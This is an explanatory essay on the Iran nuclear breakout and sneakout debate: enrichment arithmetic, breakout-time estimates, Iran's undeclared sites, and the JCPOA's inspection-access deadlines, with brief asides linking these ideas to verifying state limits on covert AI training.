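# Breakout and Sneakout: The Iran Nuclear Debate and the Detection of Covert AI Training

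## What are breakout and sneakout?

Breakout and sneakout are two ways a state can break an arms agreement. In a breakout, the state does forbidden work at facilities it has declared to inspectors, and accepts that the inspectors will soon notice. In a sneakout, it does the forbidden work at secret facilities while the declared ones operate as before. Both terms became common in the debate over Iran's nuclear program, especially in 2015, when Iran and six world powers reached a deal and politicians in Washington argued over how much warning of an Iranian bomb it would give them. Similarly, a state that had agreed to limit its AI development could cheat in data centers it had declared or in hidden ones.

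### Enrichment and centrifuges

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Enriching uranium means raising the share of U-235. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to a little under 4%, while a standard nuclear weapon needs about 90%.

Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Technicians turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a tall rotor that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235, and pipes draw off the two streams separately. One machine changes the proportion very little, so engineers connect many of them in cascades, where each stage feeds the next. The waste stream, known as tails, typically still contains 0.3 to 0.4% U-235, as Simon Henderson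 explains in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

The machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and most of the work comes early, which makes arms control harder. The standard measure of that work is the separative work unit (SWU). Henderson gives figures from a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first test of a hydrogen weapon. Producing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 170.42 SWU from natural uranium, but only 63.29 SWU from uranium already enriched to 3.67%. So a state with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has already legally done more than 60% of the enrichment work for a bomb.

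### The 2015 deal and the inspectors

Iran ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep such promises. States report their nuclear material and facilities to the agency, and its inspectors count the material, install cameras and seals, and take samples. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency's aims include detecting undeclared production at declared facilities and undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in a state. The inspectors have no power to stop a violation, but they report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states that can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

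The six powers that negotiated with Iran were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together with the European Union they went by the diplomatic name E3/EU+3. They reached agreement with Iran in Vienna on 14 July 2015, in the form of political commitments and not of a signed treaty. In the E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), almost always shortened to JCPOA, the powers undertook to lift nuclear-related sanctions, and Iran undertook, among much else:

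- to enrich uranium only at its Natanz plant, and for ten years with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1;
- to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years;
- to keep its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kg of UF6 at that level, also for 15 years;
- to do no uranium enrichment at Fordow, its other enrichment site, for the same 15 years.

Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges before the deal. The deal let it store most of the surplus under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying it, and critics immediately objected. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and broader access, and to import nuclear-related goods through a supervised procurement channel. A Joint Commission of all the parties handled disputes. Other provisions covered plutonium, the alternative bomb material, but the breakout debate was about uranium. The limits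 took effect in January 2016, and the United States left the deal in 2018.

### Three routes to a bomb

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015) two days after the agreement in Vienna. In it, he asked how Iran would cheat if it decided to, and saw three options.

Iran could openly renounce its commitments, expel the inspectors and build a bomb. The NPT allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. Inspections cannot prevent a state from leaving, but Acton thought the threat of an American attack almost certainly could.

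Iran could instead break out by using its declared material and plants to make bombs. He considered this more likely than open renunciation but still not very likely, because the IAEA monitors those plants and would almost certainly detect the attempt quickly.

The remaining route was sneakout, a secret parallel program for military purposes. Small enrichment plants are hard to find, and Iran had concealed plants before. Acton judged sneakout the most likely path to an Iranian bomb.

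Writers on Iran do not all define these terms the same way. In the Middle East Forum's *Nuclear Creepout*, Gary Gambill used "overt breakout" for a dash for a bomb at Iran's declared plants in open disregard of the inspectors, which merges Acton's open renunciation with his breakout. Merging them does not change the arithmetic, because the centrifuges and the uranium are the same. Gambill himself worried about creepout, an accumulation of small violations and exploited loopholes, each too minor to punish.

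### How long would a breakout take?

Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until the state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In its simplest form the calculation is one division:

breakout time = enrichment work needed for one bomb ÷ enrichment capacity per year

For the size of a bomb, analysts usually take the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of U-235, which means about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The work then follows from a standard formula:

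W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. With natural uranium as feed and tails of 0.4%, a plant needs about 288 kg of uranium to make one kilogram of 90% product. The formula then gives Garwin's figure of 170.42 SWU per kilogram, so the 27.8 kg for one bomb takes roughly 4,730 SWU.

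Enrichment capacity depends on how well each IR-1 performs. Henderson and Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, discuss this in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. American officials reportedly assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year for each machine, while Tehran used 0.66. At 0.9, the permitted 5,060 machines supply about 4,550 SWU a year, so producing 4,730 SWU would take a little over a year.

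The same division with richer feed shows why the stockpile mattered so much:

| Starting material | Uranium needed as feed | Work for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | about 8,000 kg | about 4,730 SWU | 12.5 months |
| 3.67% | about 760 kg | about 1,760 SWU | 4.6 months |
| 19.75% | about 130 kg | about 490 SWU | 1.3 months |

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also arrives at one year, but from different inputs. It assumes a 16 kg bomb core that requires about 4,000 SWU, and it rates each IR-1 at 0.79 SWU. Both SWU figures are lower than those above, and the differences nearly cancel. The matching result is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because combining the Wisconsin Project's lower SWU requirement with the higher centrifuge rating above would give about ten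 and a half months. With enough low-enriched uranium on hand, the Wisconsin Project's figure for the same 5,060 machines drops to 2.9 months.

The 300 kg cap matters because low-enriched uranium is "stored enrichment work", a phrase that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) borrows from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. A bomb takes roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium in the form of UF6. A state with less must make up the difference by enriching natural uranium, which is slower. Iran's permitted 300 kg of UF6 contains about 203 kg of uranium, a little over a quarter of the amount in the table. If Iran used all of it and enriched natural uranium for the rest, ideal cascades would produce enough material for a bomb in a little over ten months.

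That is weeks short of the official estimate of roughly one year, and the layout of the cascades probably accounts for the difference. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that the official estimate is based on the observed performance of the IR-1 and on the existing cascades at Natanz, which were not laid out to produce weapons-grade uranium.

The Obama administration made the longer breakout time its main selling point for the deal. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at 12 months or more once Iran had carried out its first steps. Limiting only the centrifuges or only the stockpile would not have achieved this. With 5,060 centrifuges and its old stockpile, Iran would have been a few months from having enough material for a bomb.

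Critics disputed the inputs. Heinonen and Henderson pointed to a remark by Iran's own nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, which implied about 1.3 SWU per machine and a breakout time of seven or eight months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) accepted 12 months only on the assumption that Iran would not reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges. If it did, the estimate fell to seven months. This drop is plausible because Iran had about 1,000 of these newer machines, each rated at 3 to 5 SWU a year, which together could roughly match the 5,060 IR-1s.

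Estimates also differ on how much highly enriched uranium a bomb requires. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes estimates that a moderately skilled state needs only 9 kg for a 20-kiloton weapon, about a third of the usual assumption. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that a country that has never built a bomb would probably need the full significant quantity or more, because manufacturing wastes some material.

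The Arms Control Association's larger objection is that breakout time ends too early, when Iran would have only enriched uranium gas. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former American officials thought this might take about a year, and the estimate in a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 was two years. One untested bomb would also not be much of a deterrent. These points are true, but there is a good reason to end the measure at the gas. The later steps need no large plant and are easier to hide, so enrichment is the last stage at which outsiders can expect to see much.

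### Warning, and how a secret site defeats it

A year has no value in itself. It is worth something only if other states can use it, which gives the condition on which the rest of the argument turns:

breakout time > detection time + time to decide and act

Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until other parties know of it with enough confidence to act. Heinonen roughly estimated it in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written in March 2015, before the terms were final. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks at worst, and its Board would need another week or two to take formal action. With a breakout time of one year, that would leave 11 months for sanctions, threats or bombing.

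Detecting concealed work at a declared plant would take up more of the year. Inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are tiny traces wiped from surfaces, and the laboratory results would take at least two months. A suspicious result would call for a second round of samples and an explanation from Iran, which would take at least another month. Heinonen expected a breakout time of seven to eight months under the prospective deal, and concluded that only three or four months would remain for action. A full year would leave more time, but it is easy to underestimate how long the decision to act would take. According to Heinonen and Henderson, technical experts have to reach a judgment, their political leaders have to accept it, and those leaders then have to persuade other governments.

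A secret site could leave governments no time to respond. Suppose Iran built a hidden plant with the same capacity as Natanz under the deal. It too would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, but nobody outside would know when the year began. If a foreign intelligence service found the plant after eleven months, governments would have about a month to respond, and after fourteen months the material would already exist. The deal's cap of 5,060 centrifuges would not help, because it limits only the machines that Iran admits to having.

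Speed also matters less when a plant is secret. A hidden plant with 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges would need more than five years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, which would be tolerable if nobody knew about the plant but far too slow if inspectors were watching. Heinonen warned that Iran could go faster by making low-enriched uranium at a known plant and moving it to a small undeclared one. Based on the figures in the table, this would cut the time to about two years, but Iran would have to remove material that the IAEA counts.

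Knowing that a secret program exists may not be enough either, because other governments need its location before they can demand an inspection or strike it. Gambill thought secrecy was meant more to protect the work from disruption than to keep it unknown until it was finished.

However, a secret plant takes years to build and supply before it enriches anything, and a mine, a tunnel or an odd purchase can reveal it during that time. The warning is then longer than breakout time, because enrichment has not yet started.

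## Why did critics think a secret plant was the greater danger?

The critics' case began with Iran's record, which Acton described bluntly even though he supported the deal. He wrote that Iran had enriched uranium at four facilities and had failed to declare three of them as IAEA rules required: the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, the pilot plant at Natanz, and Fordow.

### Natanz, Kalaye and Fordow

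On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group that the State Department listed as a terrorist organization, described nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Later that year satellite photographs showed both sites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The head of the IAEA asked Iran about the reports in September, but his visit, planned for October, was delayed until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a nearly finished pilot enrichment plant and a commercial plant, still under construction, for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

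Building the plants in secret did not in itself break the rules. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explains that, before 26 February 2003, Iran did not have to give the IAEA design information on a new facility until 180 days before putting nuclear material into it. Iran missed even that deadline at the pilot plant. It fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge on 25 June 2003, so the information was due by late December 2002. Iran first declared the plant on 21 February 2003 and supplied preliminary design information in May. The breach lasted a few months, and the IAEA did not include it in the further failures it listed that November. The commercial plant started up in 2007, four years after Iran had declared it. *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), therefore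 goes too far when it states that Iran built its Natanz plant in violation of its treaty obligations.

Kalaye was a more serious case. Iran had passed off the workshop as a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. In February 2003, after the IAEA raised published reports about the site, Iranian officials admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied that anyone had tested centrifuges with uranium there or anywhere else in Iran. They first refused to let inspectors in, then opened part of the site in March and all of it in May. When inspectors took samples in August, they found particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared inventory.

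Iran also had to account for 1.9 kg of UF6 missing from cylinders it had imported in 1991. It first blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. It still attributed the particles to contamination on imported parts.

The agency's November report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), recorded Iran's admission that it had been developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. The quantities of material were small, and the agency had no evidence so far of a link to a weapons program. But the length of the concealment was alarming, because inspectors had been working at Iran's declared sites since the 1970s. In 1992, when by Iran's later account its centrifuge program was about seven years old, Iran let inspectors visit any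 site they chose, and the agency reported that everything it saw was consistent with peaceful use.

In a letter of 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog seeking access to new Iranian fuel enrichment plant*, 2009). Four days later, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building a clandestine plant in a mountain near Qom (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). An Iranian statement rejected the word "clandestine" because the letter had come first (Iran Watch, *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*). Inspectors entered the plant on 26 October (IAEA, 2009).

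Whether Iran had broken the declaration rule depended partly on when construction began. In February 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule, and it then dated the start of construction at Fordow to the second half of that year. Satellite images showed construction there in 2002 and 2004 and continuously from 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. If the tunnel was meant for enrichment from the start, Iran declared it late even on its own reading of the law. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) sets out Iran's side, including its nuclear chief's explanation that Fordow would keep the program going after an attack on the other sites.

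The IAEA's Board rejected the legal argument. In a resolution circulated by the UN Security Council (2009), the Board found that the late notice was inconsistent with Iran's obligations and that the construction breached Iran's duty to suspend enrichment work. According to RIA Novosti's *UN nuclear watchdog suspects Iran of hiding information* (2009), the agency also told Iran that, because of the late declaration, it was less confident that no other hidden sites existed.

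Routine inspections of declared material uncovered none of these sites. An opposition group exposed Natanz, published reports led the IAEA to Kalaye, and Western governments revealed Fordow to the public. Defenders of inspections can fairly point out that all three were discovered before Iran had made material for a bomb, but the record can include only the sites that somebody found.

### What American intelligence expected

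In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged with "moderate confidence" that if Iran made highly enriched uranium for a weapon, it would probably use covert facilities rather than its declared sites (key judgments reprinted in Treverton 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*). "Moderate confidence" meant that the information was plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated for a firmer judgment.

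The judgment attracted little attention because the estimate opened with the finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. President George W. Bush called that sentence "eye-popping". The agencies counted covert enrichment as part of the weapons program, and they thought Iran had probably not resumed it by mid-2007. Workers had been digging at Fordow since 2006, which casts some doubt on that view. The estimate may still have been right, because a tunnel is not yet an enrichment plant and Iran says it assigned the site to its nuclear agency only later in 2007.

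Intelligence officials repeated the estimate's main findings through early 2012. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, a defense of the 2015 deal, also accepts the agencies' view that Iran would be more likely to use secret sites.

The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2007) published a dissenting critique, which argued that intelligence is least reliable when it assesses intentions, and that the declared plant at Natanz might be Iran's best option even if Americans would have chosen another. The objection was reasonable, because a state that can make a bomb's worth of material at a declared plant before anyone can react has little reason to build a second plant in secret. Sneakout becomes more attractive as other states close off breakout.

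By 2015 critics were also questioning whether American agencies could find a secret plant at all. At a March hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2015), a member said that a Defense Department assessment from the year before had found the United States unable to detect covert nuclear sites in Iran. The member added that Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, had told the same subcommittee something similar. Both accounts are a politician's summary, made during an argument. Hayden's warning, as the member reported it, applied as long as Iran blocked access to its facilities, which the deal was supposed to change.

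### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to find

A nuclear reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect, but a small centrifuge plant uses a modest amount of electricity, releases very little uranium, and can fit into an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel.

The best-known example is North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. The United States had suspected for well over a decade that North Korea had an enrichment program, but it did not know about the plant until the North Koreans showed it to a group of former American officials in 2010. Michael Eisenstadt, a military analyst at the Washington Institute, recalls the episode in War on the Rocks' *How the Iran Deal Could Complicate U.S. Efforts*. He expected Iran to hide some sites "in plain sight" in the same way, because putting everything underground would be too expensive.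 Kalaye had been above ground. Iran also has hundreds of bunkers and tunnels built for other purposes, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work out which of them, if any, held centrifuges.

Better centrifuges make the problem worse. In November 2014, Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, said that 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges starting from natural uranium could produce enough material for one bomb in a year, 2,000 in six months, and 4,000 in three months (The Washington Times, 2014). If one bomb requires 4,730 SWU, his figures imply that each machine produces about 4.7 SWU a year, near the top of the usual range of 3 to 5. At 3 SWU a year each, 1,000 machines would need about 19 months.

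Even the slower figure is a large change, since the same work takes more than 5,000 IR-1s to do in a year. JINSA rates two later models, the IR-6 and the IR-8, at roughly 8 and 16 times the output of an IR-1. If those ratings held, a hidden plant would need between 300 and 700 machines. In 2019 Iran apparently still had serious trouble with both models, so the ratings were estimates of what the machines might one day do. But the trend toward better machines favors sneakout. When Iran installs them at a declared plant, inspectors can count them and recalculate the breakout time. A secret plant would need fewer machines, and so less space and fewer purchases that might give it away.

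Heinonen also warned that inspectors could not rule out that Iran was already hiding thousands of IR-2ms, though he had no evidence that it was. In his March 2015 paper for the Washington Institute, he wrote that Iran could be running an entirely separate production line, from mining to enrichment. The IAEA could not exclude this because Iran had not let it verify that its declarations were complete. He wanted the agency to establish how many centrifuges were in the country and where they were. Without that baseline, a machine that Iran had never declared would not show up as missing.

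Some later writers use "sneakout" in another sense. In The Hill's *How Iran's nuclear breakout easily could become a 'sneakout'*, JINSA's Jonathan Ruhe applies it to a dash at declared plants with centrifuges so fast that Iran would have its material before inspectors noticed. That is still a breakout, but one that takes less time than detection. Faster centrifuges would increase both dangers, though, because they would also make a secret plant smaller.

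### What the critics wanted, and what Acton replied

David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, testified to the House while negotiators were still working on a long-term deal with Iran. Albright (2015) said the interim deal already in force had strengthened monitoring at declared sites but had done little to help the IAEA find covert ones. He said a long-term deal would have to do both, and he doubted that Iran would agree to adequate verification unless it fundamentally changed its attitude to inspectors.

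Eisenstadt, writing after the deal was done, thought it would help intelligence services in some ways and hurt them in others. With sanctions lifted, more foreigners would visit Iran and more Iranians would travel, which would give Western agencies more chances to recruit sources. But new factories and construction projects would make a covert plant harder to pick out. The deal also allowed other states to help Iran protect its nuclear facilities against sabotage, and the same help might block the cyber-spying those states relied on. Over time, Washington might move its analysts to other crises, especially if Iran appeared to be complying.

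He also doubted that governments would act on what they found. They would have political and commercial stakes in the deal, and many would rather live with an Iranian bomb than lose the deal. Any new tunnels might also be deeper than Fordow, which he thought was probably at the limit of what America's largest conventional bombs could destroy. If he was right, finding a secret plant early might not be enough to stop it.

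JINSA added the possibility of secret cooperation with North Korea. The Washington Institute's *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* considers two forms of secret foreign help: a supplier selling Iran fissile material and another country hosting an Iranian production plant. Inspections inside Iran would not detect either. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether any country would agree to take part.

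Acton accepted most of the diagnosis and did not claim that inspectors were sure to find a secret plant. But he disagreed about how to judge the deal, and asked whether sneakout was more likely with it or without it. He thought sneakout was much more likely without the deal, because the IAEA would then have far weaker powers to search.

He reasoned that a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges. Before the deal, Iran might have diverted both from its declared program. The deal extended monitoring to centrifuge components and to yellowcake, the concentrated ore from which centrifuge feed is made. Iran would therefore have to build a secret supply chain as well as a secret plant, and each additional secret activity would give somebody another chance to notice. With a supervised procurement channel in place, undeclared imports would be evidence of cheating.

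Testing is a further obstacle, according to the Arms Control Association. Countries developing nuclear weapons typically test them, and a nuclear explosion in Iran would very likely be detected. To stay hidden, Iran would have to rely on an untested design. That would be a serious drawback if it needed a dependable arsenal, but a smaller one if it only wanted its enemies to think it might have a bomb.

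Acton's argument is hard to dispute on inspection powers alone, since without a deal Iran would have owed the IAEA less information and access. But his comparison leaves out the effects that worried Eisenstadt, such as increased trade and governments' reluctance to endanger an agreement. It also assumes that the alternative was no deal, while many critics were comparing the agreement with a stricter one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that it was not too late to deny Iran any viable chance of a successful breakout. It also argued that the administration benefited from a common misconception that Iran was eight weeks from a weapon, when it was at least eight weeks from having even the material for one. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether more pressure would have produced a stricter deal. Someone who thought so could agree with everything Acton wrote about centrifuges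 and still oppose this agreement.

### Why negotiators still led with breakout time

Although both sides thought a secret plant was the more likely route, the administration promoted the deal by emphasizing breakout time at the declared plants. Part of the reason was political. The Crisis Group predicted in *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (March 2015) that Congress would judge any agreement chiefly by this number. Breakout time was also useful in negotiation, because centrifuges and kilograms of uranium can be counted and traded against each other. Nobody could calculate a comparable figure for the chance of finding a hidden plant.

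The powers also had a strategic reason to lengthen Iran's breakout time. If they had only improved the search for secret sites and left breakout time at two or three months, the declared plants would have remained the quicker route to a bomb. The Arms Control Association describes the aim as making a breakout harder and less attractive, since Iran already knew how to build a bomb and no agreement could remove that knowledge.

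The limits that lengthened breakout time also made sneakout harder. Even if Iran had moved its entire permitted stock of low-enriched uranium to a hidden site unnoticed, it would have had only about a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb.

So the limits were useful against both routes, but "one year" was a poor summary of how safe the deal was. If the negotiators had kept the caps on centrifuges and uranium but given up the Additional Protocol and the monitoring of centrifuge parts, the official breakout time would still have been one year, even though a secret program would have been much easier to run. Politicians used the number as a measure of the whole agreement, but it covered only the route that both sides considered less likely.

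### Creepout

Gary Gambill of the Middle East Forum thought the focus on breakout and sneakout missed what Iran was most likely to do. Both would require its leaders to decide to build a bomb and risk everything they had gained from the deal. He expected them to keep complying only as far as they had to. The resulting creepout could be open or covert, and some of it would be legal.

His main example was the uranium cap. Iran's centrifuges would keep producing low-enriched uranium, and Iran had to dilute anything over 300 kg or sell it abroad. Apparent inefficiency might mean that an extra 100 kg was always somewhere in the process, still recoverable, and a machine breakdown or a truck drivers' strike might sometimes raise that to 150 or 200 kg. Gambill doubted that anyone would cancel the agreement over this excess, which he estimated could shorten a breakout by a month or so. His estimate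 is consistent with the figures used earlier for the permitted centrifuges, by which an extra 100 kg of UF6 saves about three weeks and an extra 200 kg about six.

He thought the surplus centrifuges in storage gave Iran a similar opening. Analysts disagreed about whether reinstalling a sizable number would take a few months or several. The deal did not explicitly bar Iran from training crews to do it faster.

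Gambill thought the penalties made all this worse. As he read the agreement, the other parties could restore sanctions only through a Security Council resolution. He quoted Robert Satloff, the director of the Washington Institute, who concluded that there would be "no punishments for anything less than a capital crime". A threat to end the whole agreement may deter Iran from building a secret enrichment plant, but Iran would not believe that the other parties would carry it out over 50 kg of uranium that left the country a month late.

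This problem differs from sneakout because inspectors might promptly detect and report every one of these violations, yet governments might never decide that the latest small step justified a response. Eisenstadt, who called the same pattern a "crawlout", thought ambiguous or gradual violations would make military action especially hard to justify to other countries.

Acton's test applies here too. Without a deal there would have been no 300 kg cap to exceed, and an Iran slightly over the limit was still much further from a bomb than it had been before 2015. Gambill's example would shorten a breakout time of about a year by only a month or so. The danger was that many such steps would add up and that other governments would get used to them. A scale of smaller penalties would have met the objection more directly than better inspections could, but it would have given the parties more to argue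 about.

Iran's past behavior supports Gambill's view of its preferences. *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* says Iran prefers slow, incremental progress and notes that its program had run for nearly thirty years without becoming a crash effort. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds similar behavior between 2023 and 2025, when Iran quietly advanced its weapons-related work and tried to lower tensions instead of rushing to build a bomb. This supports Gambill's prediction only indirectly, because the United States had left the deal years earlier and Iran was no longer committing small violations in order to keep the deal's benefits. Israel and later the United States attacked Iran despite its caution.

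## Could inspectors reach a suspect site in time?

Acton's defense of the deal depended on the IAEA's powers to search for a secret plant. The most disputed of those powers was access to places Iran had not declared. Two older agreements already allowed inspectors to visit such places, but neither set a deadline for settling a dispute if Iran refused.

Under its basic safeguards agreement with Iran, the agency can ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. If they cannot agree, the director general would normally report the deadlock to the Board, according to *Inspections and Monitoring*, another chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal. The Additional Protocol makes visits more routine. Its "complementary access" requires two hours' notice when inspectors are already working at the same nuclear site, and 24 hours everywhere else. The agency can also use it to follow up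 a question or an inconsistency at an undeclared location, though it must normally let Iran explain first. If Iran is "unable" to provide access, it must promptly make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way, but a government that wants to stall can argue for months about what is reasonable.

### The 24-day clock

The JCPOA added a deadline for access, under a provision that was to last 15 years. The procedure, in Section Q of the first annex in the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), applies to undeclared locations, including military bases, where the IAEA suspects undeclared nuclear material or activities, or "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA". That last phrase covers some weapons work that the deal banned but that needs no nuclear material, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the IAEA believed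 in 2017 that the Additional Protocol would let it do 90 to 95 percent of its work on that ban, and Section Q was the fallback for the rest.

The agency begins by telling Iran what worries it and asking for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it requests access in writing, with its reasons and the relevant information, and the clock starts. Iran may propose another way to settle the concern, so a request does not always end in a visit. If Iran refuses throughout, another party complains at once, and everyone uses the full time allowed, the sequence is:

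| Stage | Time allowed | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| The agency raises a concern and Iran explains | no limit | before the request |
| Iran and the agency look for an arrangement | 14 days | 14 |
| The Joint Commission advises what Iran must do | 7 days | 21 |
| Iran does it | 3 days | 24 |
| The Joint Commission considers a complaint about the refusal | 15 days | 39 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days | 54 |
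| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 59 |
| The Security Council votes | 30 days | 89 |

Iran sat on the Joint Commission with the six powers and the European Union, but it had no veto. Five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members were one vote short. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed out that the Commission would only "advise" on "necessary means". That wording is weak, but the same paragraph of the deal commits Iran to carrying out those means within three days.

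Acton wrote that if Iran was still refusing access on day 25, it would be in non-compliance and sanctions could return. The complaint would first have to go through the general dispute procedure, which ended with a Security Council vote on a resolution to *continue* lifting sanctions. If the Council failed to adopt it within 30 days, the old UN sanctions would come back, so any permanent member could restore them with its veto. A state that had complained without result could also stop honoring its own commitments "in whole or in part", so the penalty could be smaller than Gambill's criticism suggested.

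Critics added up the stages, and the Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days* noted that the opening exchange had no time limit. Even without that exchange, the stages in the table total 89 days, about a quarter of a one-year breakout time. But 89 days is the wait for UN sanctions. Other governments would be warned by day 25, when Iran would be openly refusing a visit that the Commission had told it to accept.

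Asking for access could also expose a spy or a surveillance method, because the IAEA had to give Iran the basis for its suspicion. Heinonen (2015) raised this problem a week after the deal, in *Testimony on 'The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing'*, and asked what would happen if the evidence convinced only some of the powers. *Inspections and Monitoring* accepts that a government might keep such information to itself and watch or sabotage the secret site.

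### "Anytime, anywhere"

Many Americans had expected much faster access. On 2 April 2015, when the negotiators announced the outline of a deal in Lausanne, Secretary of State John Kerry said Iran had agreed to let the IAEA investigate any suspicious site, anywhere. An American fact sheet made the same claim, according to Truthout's *As Israel Lobby Pushes Full Access Inspections, US Makes False Claims*. Neither statement specified how soon inspectors would get access.

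Four days later Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, used the full phrase in two television interviews. He told CNN that there would be "anywhere, anytime" access to Iran's existing nuclear facilities. When an Israeli interviewer asked whether the IAEA could visit anywhere, anytime, Rhodes answered "Yes", then explained that for a suspicious site on a military base, the United States would go to the IAEA and get an inspection. According to an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, said that same month, "We expect to have anywhere, anytime access". By 30 June the Republican leader of the Senate and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee were both demanding that access.

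The phrase was close to the truth at declared plants, since inspectors could enter the relevant buildings at Natanz every day and would monitor the stored centrifuges continuously. Elsewhere in Iran it would have meant visits without warning, which the deal did not allow. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the agency "can't just drive up with no warning".

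When the final text came out, Kerry said he had never heard the term "anytime, anywhere" in four years of negotiating, and that Moniz had used it before joining the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kerry on Iran inspections* (2015). His account of Moniz seems inconsistent with the dates, because Moniz spoke in April, when he was already a negotiator. In *Marco Rubio says Iran deal breaks 'anytime, anywhere' inspection promise*, Jacobson (2015) rated the complaint half true for PolitiFact. Rhodes had used the words, but most officials had promised only "intrusive" inspections.

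The critics had a fair complaint about how the deal was sold, but Acton thought they overrated the importance of the unlimited access it lacked. Inspectors could not search every building in Iran, so even with unlimited access they would need evidence of where to look. Once they had it, the main question was how much Iran could destroy while they waited to get in.

### What Iran could clean up in 24 days

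Inspectors looking for secret nuclear work rely on environmental samples. Laboratories can detect less than a millionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2019), a Washington think tank. The composition of a particle can also show whether somebody has enriched or otherwise processed the uranium. (A suspected data center would leave no comparable residue.)

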